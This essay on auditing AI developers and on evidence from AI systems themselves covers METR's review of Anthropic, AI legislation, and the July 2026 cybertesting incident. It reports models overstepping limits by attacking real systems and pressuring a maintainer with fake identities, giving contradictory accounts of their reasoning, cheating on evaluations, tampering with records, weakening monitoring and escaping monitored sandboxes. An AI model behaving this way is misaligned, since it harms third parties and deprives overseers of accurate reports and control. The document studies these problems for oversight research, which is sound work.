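On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace and equipment. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company does. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and thinks evaluators should hold no shares in the companies they assess.

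METR staff also worked at Anthropic to study whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and analysed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the data included scores for unreleased models and the date on which most employees could first use each one. From those dates METR could see progress that an outsider watching public releases would have missed. But METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's own test results.

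METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade. The main published evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With every developer's models included, the figure is 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, and not everyone on its team agreed with the estimate of two.

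METR guessed that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic's staff would have been a poor guide to the size of this effect. In informal polls, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but as Brinsa notes, a researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run.

Anthropic had a contractual right to redact its non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept control of its conclusions and could tell readers when a conclusion depended on redacted material. The report also lists the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss includes estimates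 of how fast Anthropic's methods are improving and details of possible bottlenecks.

METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop progress from speeding up further, which is among its most worrying findings. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

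METR's staff at Anthropic resembled the resident inspectors at a nuclear plant in some ways. They worked there for weeks, could see data that nobody had prepared for publication, and could ask the researchers what it meant. The law requires a plant owner to give inspectors immediate access, but Anthropic could decline individual requests. Partway through the review, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company had a practical reason or expected an awkward result.

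Like resident inspectors, METR's staff could grow too close to their hosts. One member of the METR team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could affect METR's future access to companies.

METR has also worked inside OpenAI. In a three-week exercise, METR and Redwood Research, another research group, found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

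### What the public and private reports said

In August 2026, while METR was on site, Anthropic published a risk report on the question METR was reviewing and also gave METR a private version. The question mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

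In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a factor of two and considered that more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

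METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR also judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in Chan and Huamani).

Anthropic can fairly reply that its best estimate was below two and that it expected the true figure to be lower still. On that reading the public sentence was correct, but it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold and that the company thought it might have crossed it. Only somebody with both versions could have noticed the omission. In early November Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently meet" the threshold, and in an amended filing on 10 November it said it had met it, because of what it expected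 from future models.

Another METR review from the same autumn had much tighter terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They had agreed to the work before the October announcement and expect different terms in future.

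| Review | What METR had to work with | What the company could do to the published text |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report, October 2025 | Documents, written answers, one interview | Review it before publication |
| Pilot with four companies, February to March 2026 | Internal models, chains of thought, non-public information | Redact its own information, or leave silently |
| Pace of progress, August to October 2026 | Internal data and about fifteen interviews, on site | Redact anything non-public, though METR could disclose this |
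| Misalignment section, October 2026 | One internal report | Redact any part, or veto publication |

Access improved a great deal over the year, though not steadily. METR could not compel a company to hand over anything in any of these reviews.

### Secrecy and the case for voluntary access

Anthropic says that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. It said the redactions in the November assessment protected information that could help other developers move faster. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

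This defence is better than the usual appeal to trade secrecy. If a faster race between companies makes AI more dangerous, publishing methods that speed up research could do harm even while informing the public. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell which motive led to any particular redaction. Letting an official read the unredacted text in confidence would ease the problem without helping competitors. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and would accept the redactions if it could not have happened without them, but he also endorses a call for Congress to subpoena the company.

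The main argument for voluntary access is that it has worked quickly. Brinsa writes that what Anthropic provided exceeded METR's expectations. People may also speak more freely to a reviewer who cannot fine their employer, and METR's staff could learn on site which questions to ask. Coglianese and colleagues found that regulators with strong legal powers often lack that knowledge. But a company with something serious to hide is the least likely to volunteer, and an invited reviewer cannot force it to cooperate. Chan and Huamani note that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. Anthropic and others have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but such a pledge leaves each company to choose its evaluators and set their terms.

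### The law in late 2026

California's SB 53, now in force, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and, when they release a model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law does not require them to use outside evaluators, so it depends largely on whistleblowers to expose false statements about catastrophic risk.

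SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. An investigator who later doubts a redaction therefore knows the full text exists, and the company cannot plausibly claim to have lost it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation reach $1 million, less than 0.2% of any covered developer's annual revenue. If developers weigh only the gain from a violation against the penalty and the chance of detection, a fine of this size deters very little, though the embarrassment of a public case might add to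 the deterrent.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). How much the audits reveal will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors and what information they can see. Factories in Gujarat also had to undergo yearly audits, and the reports were still unreliable.

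The European Union's AI Act comes closest to giving a reviewer the power to compel information. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents and information from the companies that provide the models, and can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A company that supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the rule covers incomplete information, the Commission can punish omissions, as the NRC can under its rule for nuclear plants.

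The Commission still has to know what to ask for, and voluntary reviews could help with that. Any regulator can see from METR's table of redacted items that Anthropic has estimates of its progress in improving its methods and an analysis of its bottlenecks. A regulator with legal powers could demand those documents by name if it could show that it needed them to enforce the act.

### Grading the audits

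Outside reviews differ so much in depth that a reader learns little from hearing only that "an independent evaluator" looked at a company. One response is AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency that outside evaluators need (METR 2025). *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and many colleagues, is a more detailed proposal. They want auditors to have deep access to confidential information so that they can verify companies' claims about safety and security and compare the companies' practices with standards.

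Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and depend heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, they check continuously, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them. That level of assurance might be good enough to support an international treaty. The paper proposes the lowest level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the next as a near-term goal for the most advanced. METR's first review of the sabotage report would probably rank near the bottom. The review it did during its stay at Anthropic went deeper, but no review can approach the top level while the company may refuse requests.

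Grading audits by assurance level would make it harder for a company to pass off a brief document review as a thorough audit. The grades could mislead, though, because they describe how thoroughly the auditor looked, not how safe the company is. An AI company might advertise a high assurance level much as Wirecard advertised KPMG's inconclusive report.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in her own name, doubts that verifying companies' claims should come first. She argues that their claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. AI auditors often lack the kind of universally accepted rule that an accountant can use to test a bank balance. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to produce new evidence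 and publish as much of it as possible.

She argues that published evidence would let competing companies learn from each other's safety work, which they find hard to share privately for social and legal reasons. It would bring in outside scientists, who would be harmed by a catastrophe but gain much less than company staff do from moving fast. It would also let outsiders judge the evaluators, so a company could not easily choose a friendly one. She accepts that some redaction is unavoidable.

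These views are less opposed than they look, because agreed standards would need the kind of evidence Cotra wants, and auditors could then check companies against those standards. Companies' control over what evaluators publish is harder to reconcile with these views. Six weeks after Cotra's essay appeared on 25 September 2026, her colleagues published their assessment of Anthropic without most of the evidence they had found most informative.

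## Evidence that comes from the AI system itself

A reviewer who could read every file an AI company holds would still depend on the model, because the model wrote much of the files' content. The company also depends on the model for information when overseeing it. Anthropic's staff trained Claude, but they cannot look up why Claude did something, so they have to work it out from Claude's own account, its behaviour and what they can measure inside it.

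A developer can stop a model in the middle of a task to ask it a question, rerun the same moment a hundred times with one fact changed, or read the numbers inside the network while it works. No court or regulator can do these things to the people it reviews, such as the FBI agents behind the Carter Page applications. But the developer still has to interpret the results, and each kind of evidence can mislead even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

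| Evidence | Who controls it | How it can mislead without deceit |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers about itself | The model writes them, and the questioner chooses the wording | The model may not know why it acted, and the wording sways the answer |
| Chain of thought | The model writes it, and the developer shapes it in training and decides who reads it | It can omit reasoning, or contain bad reasoning that sounds good |
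| Behaviour in tests | The tester designs the test | The model may act differently when it suspects a test |
| Logs of actions | The developer or tester, whose software records them | Nobody may read them, or each step may look harmless |
| Measurements of internal activity | Whoever holds the model's files, usually the developer | The measuring tools can produce wrong explanations |

### The July 2026 incident

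In late July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well seven models could attack simulated computer networks. To see their full ability, it had left internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of the actions. In the worst case it tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

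Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs. Some runs had faulty instructions that appeared to rule out any permitted solution, which may have pushed the model towards forbidden ones. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the unsanctioned actions, because the model also overstepped in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

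The activity began on 25 July. AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had nothing in place to watch the agents as they worked.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulations and questioned the model about it. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. In September AISI had found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

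So the model could judge harm correctly and still not act on that judgement. A simpler explanation than hypocrisy is that a direct question prompts the model to assess the harm, while nothing during a task does. Either way, a reviewer who had only interviewed Mythos 5 would have formed too favourable a view of it.

### Asking the model

In September 2026, Anthropic published a study of four cases in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then entered a security company's live database.

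To find out what the models had understood, the researchers cut each record off at a chosen point, inserted a question and collected the model's answers. Shortly after Mythos 5 had settled on its plan, it acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. By the time it published the software, it almost never did. It also admitted possible harm more often, 27% of the time instead of 13%, when the researchers described the question as a private note that its operators would not read.

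When Mythos 5 acknowledged some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it changed its answer to say that everything was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7%. Anthropic concluded that at least one answer in each contradictory pair could not be an honest report of what the model believed, but found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

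Answers from another model, Claude Opus 4.7, were more useful. It had attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. When asked whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time, and in 75% of its answers it claimed to have authorisation. Its behaviour fitted that claim. When the researchers added a notice that access was not permitted, the share of replays in which it acted against the company fell from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator stopped it entirely. But when they asked who had authorised it, the model admitted every time that nobody had. The question may have made it reconsider, or may have suggested the expected answer, and the answers alone are not enough to tell which.

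Anthropic had already made a mistake by relying on evidence from Claude itself. In July it told the public that Claude apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September it admitted that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The UK's Investigatory Powers Commissioner had made a similar mistake with MI5's account of Agent X, although some people at MI5 knew that account was false.

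### How much the chain of thought leaves out

The chain of thought seems to be better evidence than an interview, because the model writes it while working rather than in reply to an investigator. Each new word depends on the words before it, so a long calculation may run through the written steps. But the model also does a lot of computing between words, and nothing forces it to write that down.

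Chen, Benton and colleagues measured this gap in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were often coherent arguments for the answer.

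In the September study, the problem was the quality of the model's reasoning. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the incident separately to other copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the pieces to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident itself, the model clearly stated this in its chain of thought after only about 1 in 100 of its actions. Otherwise, it explained the evidence away or ignored the question of whether the system was real. For example, when real security companies' scanners installed its software, it treated them as scripted actors in the exercise.

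Such reasoning can mislead a monitor too. Anthropic tested new automated monitors that read the chain of thought for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because its reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen did reliably catch that incident.

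A chain of thought is most revealing when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing out its reasoning, and models can now do harder tasks without writing. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked this and related properties for AISI and found many of them weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on their work, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model had managed problems that would take about six minutes.

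The researchers also instructed models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The experiment shows that models can do this when instructed, but AISI has no figure for how often they do it unprompted. OpenAI found in its own tests that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once it told them that a monitor was watching. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have acknowledged that their latest models are harder to monitor than earlier ones. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misconduct that would need long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

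### Behaviour in tests

Testing a model's behavior avoids relying on what the model says, but this only works if the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. *Test awareness* is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it may be under evaluation. A model doesn't need special cunning to recognize this, because test environments contain many clues. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent in an isolated environment on its research platform and took some measures to disguise the location. The agent identified the institute by name and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research.

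Published figures on test awareness vary widely because they measure different things:

- A pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation in 96% of runs of one AISI test, as 凤凰网 reports. Considering the possibility is not the same as believing it.
- Anthropic gives 43% for the same model, as cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, explains. This is the share of audit transcripts in which readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. Three earlier models scored between 32% and 36%.
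- An earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The rate rose sharply in scenarios about resisting shutdown and working with high autonomy, where an evaluator most needs natural behaviour.

None of these numbers measures how much the awareness changes behaviour, and cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of that for Mythos 5.2. To see why it matters, suppose a model misbehaves half the time when it thinks a situation is real and never when it suspects a test, and that it suspects a test in 96% of runs. The tester will observe misbehaviour in 0.04 × 0.5, or 2%, of runs. A model that misbehaves 2% of the time whether or not it suspects a test would produce the same result.

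A test can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that believes nothing is real may do things it would otherwise avoid. Anthropic's experiments count against this charitable explanation of Mythos 5's attacks. When Anthropic replayed the moment at which the model committed to its plan and added evidence that the systems were real, the model noted that they might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%. It went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the added evidence. Only an unambiguous statement that it was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the software by that route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence of a problem even if the model describes the situation as simulated in its reasoning.

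Replays also show that a single run proves little. In another of the incidents, an unreleased research model broke into outsiders' systems but stopped once it recognised a real company's name. When Anthropic reran that moment many times, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays.

Newer models have done better in simulated versions of the incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs of one scenario, and its successors Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The successors did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic and AISI, which both analysed the AISI incident, interpret such improvements differently, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, while AISI cannot rule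 out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test. Anthropic's explanation has some support from a separate test, in which more training on good conduct reduced biased reasoning. Both explanations may be partly right. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, raises the possibility that models are becoming both safer and harder to monitor.

A high score on a capability test may partly reflect cheating. In July AISI reported cheating in all its evaluations of cyber skills. According to The Decoder, models searched for answers online or attacked systems outside the test.

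Anthropic has adjusted its conclusions somewhat. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, raises the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from a model acting against its developers' intentions from "very low" to "low" because the incidents had increased the company's uncertainty.

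### Logs, and how long detection took

The log of a model's actions is written by the surrounding software rather than by the model, so it is the closest equivalent here to a bank's reply to an auditor, provided the agent cannot alter it. In the July incident, the agent edited its earlier public posts to look harmless, but AISI still had its own transcripts. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra agents tried to tamper with their own run records and weaken the monitoring of internal work. The agents' reasoning remained transparent in those cases.

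Even a complete log helps only if somebody recognises what matters in it. AISI tested this by having models try to escape a simulated isolated environment while a monitor examined their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected environment, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without an alert in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It declined to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in roughly 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

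Companies can also overlook plain misconduct because they have so many logs. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents on 30 July. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, it noticed that the search had missed a batch of transcripts. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January, which had taken about seven months to detect. Anthropic then searched some 481 million transcripts. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no other case as serious. Anthropic was relying on its own model to read the records of its own models, though people could not have read that many transcripts.

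In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, so it could no longer solve its task. It tried to give up, but a configuration error in the test software blocked the command, and it tried seven more times later in the run. It also broke into an outside party's machine, which it took to be part of the exercise. There it collected login details and read one person's personal information. The session ended when the model used up its token budget.

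Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than about the other three, largely because the model had tried to stop. But the transcript had contained the evidence of the break-in since January, and the company could notify the affected party only after finding the transcript in August.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity. As a model processes text, it turns each word or part of a word into long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers look for patterns in these activations that correspond to particular ideas, such as doubt or flattery. The model does not choose which patterns researchers examine, so the method doesn't rely on the model's own account of what it is doing.

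Researchers can test auditing methods by giving a model a hidden aim and seeing whether auditors find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that score models during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three found it, using interpretability tools, searches of the training data and probing conversations. The fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. The result supports giving auditors deeper access, but it does not show how much interpretability contributed, because there were few teams and they used several methods.

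In December 2025 AISI published a harder version of the game. One team trained some models to underperform on purpose, and auditors tried to detect them with ten methods, some of which used the models' internal activity. The auditors could not reliably tell the underperformers from ordinary models.

In its September 2026 study, Anthropic applied two tools to real misconduct. One produces a paragraph describing what a set of activations seems to represent. The other measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. Mythos 5's chain of thought explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 actions, and the first tool indicated "this is real" for 44 of them (19%). The second tool found traces of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of the positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, against 8.2% in comparable text, although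 the model had written no such words.

Anthropic says these results are inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggest that the model had doubts it did not write down. The first tool can produce false explanations. It also described some of the model's answers to follow-up questions as "building a justification for continuing", which might indicate a hidden motive or might just summarise the text, since the model was arguing for continuing. Anthropic's researchers say they trust the chain of thought and the model's answers most because they have more experience interpreting them. That is reasonable while the tools are immature, but it leaves the company relying on the evidence that had misled it in July.

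The secrets planted in 2025 had known answers, so the organisers could count successes. Nobody planted anything in Mythos 5, and no outside record shows what it "really" took the internet to be, so agreement between several methods is the best evidence available. The internal measurements, the edited replays and the contradictory answers all suggest that the model's stated confidence was unjustified. The evidence that it knew the truth is much weaker.

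Outsiders can measure a model's internals only if the developer lets them. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators now need this access because behavioural results are less reliable when models recognise tests. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the four incidents, giving it wide access to transcripts and allowing employees to share confidential information.

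## Reviewing an agent more capable than its reviewers

FirstEnergy's engineers knew more about their reactor's lid than the NRC did, and MI5's officers knew more about Agent X than the judges did. But they did not reason better than their reviewers, who understood the videotape and the recording once somebody produced them. A highly capable AI delegate could both know more and reason better than its reviewers, so giving them the facts might not be enough. In mathematics, AI systems have already out-reasoned people by solving problems that had gone unsolved for more than a century.

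### What the human remedies relied on

In the human cases, false accounts left traces that the overseen party did not control. The Philippine banks kept their own records, and Iran could not remove every particle of enriched uranium from a workshop. An AI agent's work also leaves evidence it cannot edit, such as whether a payment arrived. Digital records are less secure, because an agent that writes the code, runs the servers and summarises the logs may control most of the evidence about itself. OpenAI has reported agents that tried to tamper with their own run records. People can keep the logs out of an agent's reach, but this gets harder as they give it control of more systems.

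Reviewers could usually understand the evidence once they saw it. The inspector who did not grasp what the rust at Davis-Besse meant was an exception, and an expert could have told him. There may be no expert who can explain the evidence about a very capable agent. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that AI systems may rest their conclusions on arguments that people cannot follow and make mistakes that no person would make. For example, an agent designing a secret test of another model might put the word "test" in a file name that the model can read, a mistake that a human reviewer would not think to look for.

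Punishment deterred some people, but FirstEnergy's staff misled the NRC despite the risk of prosecution. An AI agent has no salary or liberty to lose. Its developer can retrain it, but the result depends on what the trainers can see. Bowkis and colleagues point out that training a model on human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Fines are as effective against the company behind the agent as they were against FirstEnergy. Researchers have begun to study how to reward honesty in agents whose aims and abilities are unknown, according to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026).

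Some insiders, such as Pav Gill and Kei Sugaoka, spoke out. Each had a conscience and a view of events separate from their employer's. Thousands of copies of one AI model share their training, so if one copy would keep quiet, the others probably would too. The developer's human staff can still speak out, but only about what they have managed to discover.

Somebody also usually had an interest in contradicting the official account, as the BBC, Wirecard's short sellers and FirstEnergy's insurer did. This condition may be the easiest to recreate for AI, because a developer can train one system to attack another's claims.

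### What only an AI's reviewers can do

A reviewer can ask ten copies of an AI agent to write the same application independently and compare the drafts, which was impossible with the FBI's case agent on the Carter Page application. If seven drafts mention an interview that the submitted version leaves out, the reviewer knows what to ask about. Copying therefore gives some help with completeness, which human reviewers mostly lacked. It also makes back-checks easier, because a second audit by an AI agent needs only computing time. A reviewer can also plant errors in the material and count how many the agent reports.

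Police question suspects separately because people who have invented a story find it hard to agree on the details. Copies of a model can reach the same false answer without coordinating because they learned the same things, so matching answers from ten copies are much weaker evidence than matching accounts from ten witnesses.

Software can also record every action an agent takes, whereas much of what mattered at MI5 and Enron happened in conversation. But people may have to rely on another model to read the records, as Anthropic did. Only someone who has the agent's model can copy or rerun it, so an outside regulator would need the developer's cooperation to do any of this.

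### Claims that are cheap to check

A weaker party can judge a stronger one's answer when it is hard to find but easy to check, like a completed sudoku. Mathematics has the clearest examples. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, usually by a computer, down to the basic rules of logic.

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Nobody could have read it in a day, yet the volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it the next day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists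 what they confirmed:

- The formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis.
- The code compiles.
- The code proves exactly that statement.
- The proof is valid, according to several checking programs that different people wrote in different programming languages.

The checking programs ran on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original could not have interfered with them.

When a checker can verify the proof of a claim, it doesn't matter how honest or clever the author is. Reviewers also don't need to look for omissions separately, because the checker rejects any proof that lacks a necessary step.

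People still have to check that the computer proved the right statement. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, shows how easily a careless version could include zero, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In October 2026 OpenAI published Lean code with about 290 of its mathematics papers, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who heard only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did.

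Checking can also require equipment the reviewer lacks. When Anthropic asked the blog's author to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to provide a bigger one. The Senate's investigators similarly relied on the CIA's computers to read its files. The Riemann proof did not have this weakness, since dozens of people compiled it themselves.

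A proof can pass a computer check without people understanding it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the Lean proof passed his own computer checks on 21 November. His 265-page draft guide, dated the next day, left human readers to take 13 steps on trust.

Few decisions by review bodies are this easy to check. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish "crisp" tasks, on which experts reliably agree about what is correct, from "fuzzy" ones, on which reasonable experts may differ. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. The NRC's risk estimate for Davis-Besse involved both kinds. A computer could have confirmed the arithmetic, which was crisp, but no program could have checked whether the estimate covered everything it should have, such as corrosion of the lid. Whether an AI model is safe to release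 is also a fuzzy question, even if every number in the safety report is right.

### Debate between AI systems

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to help people judge answers they cannot check alone. Two AI systems argue before a human judge, and each is rewarded only for winning. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

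Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate how many prime numbers there are below about a billion. Alice gives a total and a count for each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of the two counts must be false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob picks again, and after 30 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check Alice's addition and whether that number is prime. Irving and colleagues prove that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can check only easy problems could settle a far larger class of problems this way, including who wins a game of Go with a limited number of moves.

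A debate about software could narrow in the same way, from whether a large program works to which version of one component it uses, which the judge can look up. But debate cannot supply a fact that neither side can show. Irving and colleagues note that there is no point debating whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. The BBC's special advocates had much the same problem when MI5 gave them a false answer.

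Debate is also weak when Alice can make her argument too complicated to attack. Suppose she splits a false claim into a thousand technical sub-claims, one of which is false. Bob may know the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the false sub-claim, and if he challenges one at random, he will almost certainly pick a true one. Barnes and Christiano described this "obfuscated arguments problem" in *Debate update* (2020), after trying debate with human debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters could often build such arguments, and the researchers had no fix.

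*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by having the debaters write out the whole argument in a form a person can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this can be impractical, because the full argument may be far too long to write out even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

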